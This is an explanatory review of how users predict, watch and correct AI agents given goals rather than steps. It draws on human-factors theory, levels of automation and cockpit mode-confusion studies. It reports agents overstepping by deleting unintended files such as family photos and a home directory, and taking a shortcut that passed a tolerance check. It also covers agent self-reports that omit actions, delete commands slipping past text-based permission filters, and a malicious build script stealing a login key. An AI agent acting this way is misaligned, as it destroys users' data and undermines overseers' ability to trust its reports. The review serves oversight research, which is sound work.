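# How users understand and oversee AI agents that are given goals instead of steps

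## What changes when a user gives a goal instead of steps

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a new instruction for each. For example, an agent with access to a disk can tidy it, rather than explain how to, as a chatbot would. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe coding agents as the dominant kind, with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini reaching millions of users. People also run agents for data analysis, system administration and everyday chores on their own computers.

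A user usually tells an agent what outcome they want and lets it choose the steps. This arrangement, called goal-level delegation, saves work because the user does not need to know the steps. Not knowing them also makes oversight harder. Oversight includes setting limits for the agent, watching it, stepping in and checking its work.

### How an agent carries out a goal

Suppose a user types "free up space on my laptop" into an agent that can reach the laptop's files. The harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions, memory and instructions, passes the request to the model with a description of the available tools. The model cannot access the disk itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as running a command that lists the largest folders. The harness runs the command, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and returns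 the result to the model, which produces the next call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle, in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, dozens of actions can follow one another, and the user can interrupt at any point. According to Zhong and colleagues, a long session can run to hundreds of rounds.

While the agent works, the user sees some version of the trace, the record of the agent's actions and comments. At the end, the agent writes a self-report, a message saying what it has done, such as "I removed old caches and installers and freed 42 GB." The model generates this message the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the message can omit things or get them wrong. The trace is better evidence, but it may show that a command ran without showing everything the command did. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary-looking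 build command runs a malicious script that reads the user's private login key and alters a configuration file, and neither the user nor the agent can tell this from the command's text.

### What the goal leaves open

Someone who types a command to delete one named installer from the Downloads folder has already picked the file, the operation and the extent of the change. "Free up space on my laptop" fixes none of these. The agent has to settle, one way or another:

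- what counts as unneeded: old files, large files, duplicates, or only files that a program can recreate. A 40 GB folder of raw video might be rubbish or the only copy of a wedding;
- whether to delete files outright, put them in the Trash, compress them, or move them to an external disk or a cloud account;
- where to look, which matters most for folders that synchronise with other devices, since a deletion there can spread;
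- when to ask. How much a machine may settle on its own is what engineers rank on scales of automation;
- how much space is enough, and so when to stop;
- what to mention at the end.

Passi and Singh (2026) write in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data Society, that the user of an agent delegates discretion as well as action. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, consider this unavoidable because people delegate in short, high-level requests that do not define how to do the work. They say the agent's discretion extends to reporting.

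In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle decisions that an instruction leaves open. They took 69 software-maintenance tasks, many of them deletions and clean-ups, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, keeping the files and tools the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how uniquely they identified the object, and whether the work touched a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both. Vague references such as "the old one" sharply raised the number of wrong targets, while signs of high stakes barely made the agents more hesitant. The instructions were deliberately vague and confirmation prompts were switched off, so these results don't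 give a failure rate for ordinary use. They do show that agents tend to guess more often than they ask when a goal leaves a decision open.

Wording that sounds harmless can lead an agent to a harmful guess. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines everyday requests that lead computer-using agents to cause damage. One cluster of risky wording, with 35.6% of the cases, includes phrases such as "clean up", "only the final version" and "optimize storage". Agents acted on these by deleting originals or overwriting sources until one tidy output remained. "Free up space" is a similar phrase. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes a report close to the laptop example. In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov said that Claude Cowork, asked to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, had deleted a folder with about 15 years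 of family photos.

Experienced users try to leave fewer decisions to the agent by giving it more detail. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, write up a long project once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They gave the colleague a high-level aim and room to explore, but gave the AI exhaustive, step-by-step instructions. Such detail can settle some open decisions, but only those the user thinks of beforehand, and the user has not really delegated any step they write out. Detail also doesn't prevent simple mistakes by the model. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that names the user's home directory,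 and had deleted the real home directory by mistake, which a more precise goal would not have prevented.

### Mental models, functional and structural

Whether the agent's choices surprise the user depends on the user's mental model, or the working beliefs a person uses to predict a system, covering what it does and how it works. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks that a computer remembers typed text when someone presses "save". The belief is crude, but it correctly predicts that switching off without saving will lose the work. Norman held in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) that mental models guide much of people's behaviour even though they are incomplete and inaccurate.

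A functional mental model covers what a system does and how to use it, and a structural model also covers how the system works inside. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI writing assistants, but the distinction also applies to agents. On the laptop, a functional model might be "it finds big files I haven't opened in a while, and it asks before it deletes anything." A structural model might be "the model proposes commands, and the harness checks the text of each command against a list of patterns to determine whether to ask me."

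The structural model exposes a hole in the functional one. Harnesses that filter commands by their text, as Zhong and colleagues found, can stop the usual delete command and let through a line of Python that has the same effect. A user who has answered ten prompts about the usual command may reasonably conclude that the agent always asks, and will be wrong the first time it deletes by another route. (A false belief about which permission setting is currently active is a different error, mode confusion, familiar from aircraft cockpits.)

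Knowing how a system works does not reliably make people better supervisors. Rismani and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control override it more successfully than drivers who know only the buttons, yet in their own experiment, people who were given an explanation of how the system worked let more errors through. Even a good understanding of how an agent works doesn't let users predict everything they want to know. For example, a user may know that a deletion might skip the Trash, but not which folder the agent will treat as unneeded today, partly because the same goal in the same situation can lead to different actions.

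Users also have to build their mental models from poor material. Norman called this material the system image, meaning everything about the system that the user encounters, including the controls, manual and error messages. Much of an agent's system image is fluent prose. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1997) warned that people who encounter a machine with human-like speech come to expect it to fully understand human goals. The professionals that Petridis and colleagues studied instead wrote instructions for an agent they expected to take them literally and miss their intent. They never ran their instructions, so the study records their beliefs about agents but cannot show whether those beliefs were right.

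### Norman's two gaps

Norman's 1986 chapter also describes two gaps between a person and any machine. People have goals in their own terms, such as a letter that looks right, while the machine has its own states and controls. The gulf of execution is the gap between an intention and the commands that would carry it out. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine displays and an understanding of whether the result meets the goal.

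In his worked example, someone prints a draft letter and wants to "improve the appearance of the letter". That intention does little to specify what to do, so the writer forms a second one, to turn the indented paragraphs into block paragraphs, and then a third, to replace every ".pp" in the source file with ".sp". The writer then types the commands. To check the result, the writer forms a fourth intention, to format the file and look at it. The writer can then compare the outcome with each earlier intention by checking whether the codes have changed, whether the paragraphs are in blocks, and whether the letter looks better.

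The user forms only the first intention, and the agent handles everything below it. The gulf of execution shrinks to a sentence of plain English, which is most of the attraction. The gulf of evaluation widens, because a user who never formed the lower intentions has nothing at those levels to compare the result with. The laptop shows 42 GB free, which satisfies the only intention the user had. To judge whether the agent deleted only files nobody needed, the user has to decide what counts as unneeded after the files are gone.

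Passi and Singh observed something similar in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly, then average those. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Passi and Singh place this error in what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can drift from the user's meaning at either step.

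Reviewing an agent's work takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reviewing is also harder after a delay. Norman observed that when results arrive late, people may no longer remember the details of what they intended or did. He found his own refrigerator almost impossible to operate because it took 24 hours to respond to a change of its dials. An agent that works for an hour while its user is in a meeting creates the same difficulty.

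*Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) adapts Norman's scheme for AI. It splits the gulf of execution into a specification gulf (saying what one wants) and a process gulf (controlling how the system does it), and replaces the gulf of evaluation with a validation gulf (verifying and understanding the output). The split suits agents well, because a user can specify clearly that only duplicates should be removed and still not know whether the agent identifies them by content or by file name.

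An agent can help across the second gap too, since the user can ask it to list every deleted file and the reason for each deletion, but that list is another self-report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can see into the loop independently. A list written by the agent under inspection does not meet that condition, but a list produced by the file system would.

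### Predict, see, change

Whether a user can control an agent involves three separate questions: whether the user can predict what the agent will do, see what it is doing or has done, and change its course or undo the result. These correspond to three properties in *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al.), a method for designing teams of people and robots: predictability (others can reasonably rely on a team member's actions when planning their own), observability (others can see a team member's status and knowledge of the task) and directability (others can influence what a team member does).

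On the laptop, a user may be able to see, predict or undo what the agent does without being able to do all three. A user who watches every command scroll past may still not have expected the agent to start on the photo folder. Another may correctly predict that it will empty the Downloads folder but have no way to get the contents back. A third may have a full backup but notice the loss only after the backup has been overwritten. Davidov's family recovered their photos through a feature of Apple's iCloud, which was not part of the agent.

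Passi and Singh divide oversight into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. These map onto the same questions, with control and intervention both belonging to change. In the systems they observed, builders put most effort into intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. They point out that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and identified an information gap and a control gap, which correspond to see and change. They have no separate term for prediction, partly because their remedy is a file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it, so a wrong prediction does little harm. This protection does not cover actions that reach beyond the machine, such as uploading private files.

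Different kinds of evidence bear on each question.

| Question | On the laptop | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user predict the agent? | Which files will go, and will it ask first? | Repeated runs of the same goal; interviews about what users expect; experiments that vary what people know about the system or its plan |
| Can the user see what it does? | Which files went, and does the self-report match? | Comparisons of agents' reports with their actions; usability sessions; experiments in which people check work that contains known errors |
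| Can the user change or undo it? | Can the user stop it in time and get the files back? | Experiments on steering and approval; usage records of permissions and interruptions; failure reports that mention recovery |

Human-factors theory and cockpit studies apply to all three, but only by analogy, because an autopilot can take far fewer kinds of action than an agent with a command line. It is easy to read too much into the other sources. For instance, a usage record can show that someone pressed "allow" on a deletion, but not whether that person knew which files the command would remove.

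## Theory: levels of automation and their limits

### Ten levels

By the 1970s, work on the sea floor was getting too deep and dangerous for divers, and engineers wanted robots to do it. An operator on the surface could steer a robot's arm by hand or leave part of the job to a computer. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors the machine as it carries out the control actions. One robot arm built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let the operator record how to take a nut off a bolt, save the routine, and start it again later with one button.

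A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine decides and does, and how much the person does. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranked these divisions of work on a scale of ten levels. The table paraphrases the shorter version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and applies it to the request "free up space on my laptop".

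| Level | What the computer does | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | The user hunts through folders and deletes files by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every file and what the user could do with it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the twenty largest folders |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends deleting old installers, and the user does so |
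| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It asks for permission, then deletes them |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It deletes them in 60 seconds unless the user cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It deletes them and lists what went |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It deletes them and answers questions afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It mentions the deletions it rates as important |
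| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It frees space when it sees fit and tells nobody |

An agent rarely stays at one level. Many harnesses ask before running some commands and run others without asking, so the same agent can move between levels 5 and 7 within a minute. A user who acts on a mistaken belief about the current level makes a mode error.

The scale also combines whether the user has a say before an action with whether the user hears about it afterwards, though the two can vary independently in an agent. An agent can ask permission for a deletion, as at level 5, and then leave the deletion out of its self-report, as at level 9. Because an agent can omit actions in this way, a self-report alone is not enough to put it at level 7. The scale does not measure the size of a step either. One click at level 5 might approve the removal of a single installer or a script that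 empties forty folders.

### Four functions instead of one

Parasuraman and colleagues split the machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function at a level from low to high, and the levels can differ within one system.

Suppose the laptop agent may read the whole disk but must ask before it deletes anything. It gathers information with almost no help, collecting folder sizes and the date each file was last opened. It also does the analysis, concluding that a folder named "export_old" is a leftover. It then asks, "Delete these 214 unused files?", which puts the choice of action at about level 5. If the user says yes, the agent deletes the files on its own. If the user instead copies the commands and runs them by hand, carrying out the action becomes manual, while information gathering and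 analysis stay at the same levels.

Splitting the work this way exposes a weakness in the permission prompt. The word "unused" comes from an analysis the user never saw, so the user has less control over the choice of action than it seems. To really control that choice (the third function), the user would have to redo part of the analysis (the second).

Parasuraman and colleagues propose choosing levels mainly by their effect on the person's performance, then by other criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions. By that reasoning, an agent might be allowed to read files freely but delete them only under close control. This is hard to enforce on a command line, because a single tool call can find files, pick some by a rule and delete them. Even a command meant only to inspect or build something can change files, as in the malicious build script described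 earlier.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what people still have to do after engineers automate most of a job. Its cases come mainly from industrial process plants. Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must also watch the automation and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

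Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner again, and has to step in when the process is behaving oddly. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

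Operators also need a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A person who has to step in immediately has no time for that and acts on minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little was happening on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also calls it an "impossible task" to check decisions that a computer makes faster and from more information than any person could.

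The missing picture is certainly a problem for people supervising agents, since a user who returns after an hour doesn't know which folders the agent moved, or why. People who stop managing their own files or writing their own code could plausibly lose those skills. The vigilance result applies less directly, because a busy agent's trace shows too much activity rather than too little. Users also have one advantage over Bainbridge's operators, because they can judge better than the agent which wedding video matters, even though the agent may be able to use more commands.

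Time pressure differs too. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that people can shut down with little loss from those they must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Pausing an agent usually does little harm, so the user can stop it and think, although a pause won't restore a deleted folder.

She warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control it, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. This warning applies particularly well to agents, because an agent often tries another approach when a command fails, and a user who reads only the agent's own report may never learn that anything went wrong.

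Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training that person.

### The higher the tree, the harder the fall?

Bainbridge argued from cases and earlier research. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test whether more automation leaves people worse off when it fails. They counted a system as more automated if it automated a function to a higher level, automated a later function, or automated more functions. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties.

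They then computed Kendall's tau, a measure of whether two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. A value of +1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one reverses the other.

As the degree of automation rose, performance improved in routine operation (average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments) but worsened after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand again (−0.34 across nine). Workload tended to fall (−0.24), as did situation awareness (−0.29), a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

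The trade-off looked steepest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau averaged +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This seems worrying for agents given goals, which choose actions by definition, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, too few for a firm conclusion. Tau also measures how consistent an ordering is, not the size of the loss, so in an experiment with two conditions any significant difference counts as a perfect ±1.

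The kind of failure also matters. In these experiments, the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task, whereas an agent more often keeps working and does the wrong thing. The results for situation awareness are closer to that case because the team counted errors such as following bad advice without noticing. Those results were mixed, with five experiments finding a loss of situation awareness, four finding no effect and two finding a gain.

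### The dispute over real workplaces

Researchers then disputed how useful levels are. David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, opened a special journal issue with a paper on their weaknesses. One complaint he listed, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, was that levels do not settle who is responsible for the outcome. He admitted that experimental results conflicted but still wanted to keep levels, which he thought were handy and the best guidance available to designers. He also called for more finely graded versions. Wickens (2017) responded in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that both simplifying and elaborating the model could address some of Kaber's concerns.

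Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied to Kaber much more critically. They pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had used participants other than students, and that those four showed little sign of the predicted pattern. Air traffic controllers, for example, showed no effect on any measure. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope plant simulator with four levels of automation for their procedures. More automation did not change routine performance or workload, but it improved situation awareness, which had been predicted to decline. The improvement was large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30 (roughly, the effect accounted for 30% of the variation left after other factors).

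The plant study appeared in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the lumberjack effect, argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, its measures and its results could not support so strong a conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their view in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

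The results that Jamieson and Skraaning first listed include no figure for performance after a breakdown, so they don't test the predicted fall in performance. They can still count against the predicted benefit in routine work and the predicted loss of awareness. However, finding no significant differences is weak evidence that there are none. The gain in awareness is harder to dismiss, because it is a clear effect and the theory predicted a loss.

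For agents, the size of the trade-off probably depends on who is watching and how well they know the work. Licensed operators have years of training in a plant whose behaviour they understand, while students in a laboratory learn their task in a few hours. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a disk without knowing the commands is probably closer to the students. Better displays might also help. Slides hosted by NASA propose transparency, meaning displays that support situation awareness, as the remedy for the larger drop in performance when automation fails. Onnasch's team found no effect of display design in their 18 experiments, but thought that was too few to rule one out.

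### Why one line is not enough

Other critics object to the idea of a single scale, regardless of the experimental results. Several airlines defined strict levels for the cockpit and then dropped them, according to a report for the US aviation regulator that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations have no natural order. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on drilling automation asked the petroleum engineers there whether any of them found the levels useful, none did.

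An intermediate level of automation is not always a safe compromise either. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, by Endsley and Kaber, reports an experiment in which performance was significantly worse when a person and a machine generated options together than when either did so alone.

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, who worked on the coactive design method introduced earlier, want designers to start from interdependence instead. For each part of a job, the designer asks who could do it, who could help, and what each would need to see, predict and influence for the help to work. On the laptop, the agent can measure folders alone, but it needs the user to explain which videos matter, and the user needs a preview to explain that usefully. A level number doesn't describe these dependencies. They also distinguish autonomy as the ability to manage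 without help from autonomy as freedom from outside direction. A clumsy agent with no permission prompts is autonomous only in the second sense.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a different assumption, that more automation always means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes. Airbags have high automation and low control because nobody has time to intervene, and playing the piano has the reverse. For complex tasks with changing conditions, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as in surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts. He also quotes Sheridan's later surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

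Shneiderman rejects the idea of the computer as a teammate, on which coactive design is based, but both criticisms lead to similar advice for the laptop. The agent could do all the searching and sorting, show its proposed deletions grouped by reason, and keep the originals until the user accepts. This combines high automation with high control, but only if "control" means being able to steer and reverse the result. If it means making the individual decisions, more automation still leaves the user with less control, because a user who accepts a group of 214 files has given up 214 decisions. Shneiderman's diagram includes no way to measure the control axis, so designers can use it as a guide but not to determine whether a given agent leaves its user in charge.

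### Delegating at any level of detail

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's delegation interfaces let the operator decide how much to hand over each time. They copy the way a supervisor instructs a capable subordinate, who may receive only a goal, a full plan, or a partial plan with a few prohibitions. The best-known version, the Playbook, is named after the book of rehearsed moves in team sports. It stores each "play" as a tree of tasks, with a goal at the top and alternative methods and smaller steps below. The operator can call a play by name and let the planning software fill in the rest, or go down the tree and specify particular steps. The software then checks whether a workable plan exists within those limits.

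Researchers tested a simple form of delegation in a simulated game of capture-the-flag, in which each participant supervised up to eight robots. People did best when they could mix automated plays with manual control. This slightly increased their workload, since choosing how to delegate also takes effort.

An agent that accepts plain language seems to provide this flexibility automatically. A user can type "free up space", "free up space but leave Photos alone", or a list of exact commands. But the user and the agent have no shared tree. In the Playbook, the operator can inspect and practise a play's definition, so both sides mean the same thing by its name. "Clean up" has no such definition for an agent, so users don't find out beforehand how the agent will fill the gaps in their instructions. Editing the agent's plan before it starts can reduce this problem, if the agent then follows the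 plan.

### Scales made for AI agents

Scales for AI agents have revived the use of ordered levels. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the role left to the user.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | On the laptop |
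|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | The user goes through folders and asks what a file is for |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can edit the plan or take over | The user strikes Photos from the plan and sorts the videos personally |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks which video projects are finished |
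| 4. Approver | The agent asks only about obstacles and consequential actions | The agent asks for a yes before it empties the Trash |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has only logs and an off-switch | The user watches the free space grow |

They illustrate all five levels with one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, using the same model and tools throughout. Before writing the final report, the level 4 agent proposes a format and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. Both involve the user, but only the open question draws out information the agent doesn't have. The user also loses some means of control as the level rises. Even at level 3, the user may only be able to pause the agent and request changes, not take over the work or edit it directly.

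Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a simple one can run calculations unsupervised in the background. The claim is a useful correction to the idea that better models must have less supervision, and it echoes the distinction Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich draw between ability and freedom.

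The proposed test does not fully separate autonomy from capability. In this "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is rated level 5, the observer level, if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a user gives progressively more help, from approvals up to close collaboration, until it succeeds. The test finds the least help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its capability. An agent built to consult its user at every step could still be rated level 5 if it is capable enough to reach the success rate alone.

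A user's role in practice may also differ from the one they were assigned. A collaborator who accepts every plan unread is in effect an observer, and usage records can show how often people approve automatically. Feng and colleagues raise this problem at level 4, where they ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They also note that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the agent on the laptop misjudges this, the user may never hear about the photo folder.

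*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles to sort companies' agents by risk, and requires stricter governance at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has its own five levels, numbered from 0 to 4, and relates them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) covers both the five user roles and an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023). In level 2 of the older scale, "AI as a consultant", the AI gives advice when a person asks for it. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent leads, so "consultant" describes nearly opposite arrangements in the two scales. Users therefore learn very little from being told that an agent is "level 3" or "consultant level" unless they know which scale is meant.

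### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

All these scales describe what the user is supposed to do at each level. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that they leave out the mental demands of each role. An approver has to judge every request as an expert would, while remembering the plan, the agent's earlier actions and its current state. The paper goes further than Bainbridge, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer".

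The argument is that good oversight needs knowledge of the subject, critical judgement and situation awareness, and that prolonged use of automated systems weakens all three. Current agents do little to counteract this loss, so people approve more and examine less. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people examine even less.

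The evidence for these steps is uneven. The demands on attention are well documented, and the research described above supports the effects of automation on readiness, though it includes an unresolved dispute. For lasting loss of ability, the paper cites studies of fading skills and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the essay writers were using AI to do a task, not supervising an agent. The paper also cites experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People with intact skills could take the same shortcuts because they lacked time.

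The training loop is a prediction about what would happen if developers rewarded approval without checking how carefully people gave it. The paper supports this prediction by analogy with chatbots that earn higher ratings by flattering their users, but it does not demonstrate the loop in agents.

A direct test would follow two similar groups for several months, one that supervises agents and one that keeps doing the work itself, and measure how many planted errors each group catches. The paper reports no such test, but one of its proposed remedies would supply the data, because organisations would insert known errors into agents' output and record whether the overseer finds them. For now, the evidence better supports the weaker claim that people who delegate for long periods may lose practice at the work they are supposed to check. It is unknown whether overseeing itself causes a further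 loss.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents for its user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for its user to authorise. The difference is real, but it shows that adapting will be harder, not that people will fail to adapt. The paper has a stronger reply to those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes attention that users are already short of.

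The paper's remedies include having users record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, enforcing breaks, and separating the person who approves from the person who benefits. They also include regular practice without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift. An employer could arrange most of these, though the paper acknowledges that tracking how carefully people review is also workplace surveillance. Someone clearing space on a laptop at home has no colleague to rotate with and must approve a deletion that they themselves want finished.

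## Mode confusion: cockpit studies, formal models and their fit to AI agents

An agent that asks before running one command and runs the next without asking has changed its level of automation, and its user may not notice. Pilots met this problem decades earlier, when airliners got computers that could switch between ways of flying on their own. Aviation researchers describe the problem in terms of modes, which are states that change what the same input does or what the system may do on its own. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a person believes the system is in and its actual mode. A person who acts on that false belief makes a mode error.

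### From word processors to airliners

Early research on mode errors looked at simple devices such as word processors. In some old text editors, pressing D types the letter in one mode and deletes text in another. Someone who mistakes the mode may lose a line, but they see it disappear and can usually restore it. The editor also does nothing until somebody presses a key.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of studies for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) argued that this picture was too simple for modern airliners. A flight management system can follow a programmed route from takeoff through landing. It changes modes when a pilot tells it to, but also when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the pilot's settings would endanger the aircraft. Pilots who see no reason to step in can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing.

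The same control can also have different effects at different moments. In Sarter and Woods's account of a 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude, which would otherwise only have changed the target altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection also put it into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

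An automation surprise happens when an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator did not expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. Most of these surprises did no harm because pilots were skilled enough to recover.

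Agents, by design, take most of their actions without an immediately preceding instruction.

### What trained pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking when the flight management system had surprised them and which modes they did not understand. The 135 who replied gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Most often, a steep climb or descent had pushed the aircraft's speed out of range, so the system dropped the vertical speed the pilot had chosen and switched to another mode. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply without anyone touching a control. The largest group of reports concerned the modes for automatic climbs and descents. In 25 of these, the pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Another 54 reports were about data entries that the system rejected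 because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at once.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. The counts therefore show what kinds of surprise occurred, but not how common they were.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced, with an average of about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor sat in the other seat and played air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and said. The flight included the kinds of difficulty found in the survey and in earlier training sessions.

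Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse in less familiar situations:

- **Abandoning a takeoff.** The pilots had to explain how they would stop at 40 knots with the autothrottle, the system that controls engine thrust, switched on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it did not know what it was for.
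- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** A pilot might have to do this quickly to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none.
- **Noticing a lost signal.** When the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed, its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display.
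- **Activating a mode.** Seven pilots, including five of the six trainees, at least once entered a new target and forgot to switch on a mode that would use it. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a human colleague, who would understand that a new target is meant to be followed.

Some pilots had not been aware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Routine flights rarely exposed them, and pilots could avoid modes they found confusing.

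The study was small, the pilots were volunteers, and the flight was designed to find weak points. Some tasks asked for a description instead of an action, so 16 out of 20 is not an estimate of how many real takeoffs would go wrong. The gaps are still striking because these were professionals with formal training, while most people who use an agent have no training in its modes.

### Asiana Airlines 214

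On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The times below come from the report's second-by-second history, as reproduced in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*.

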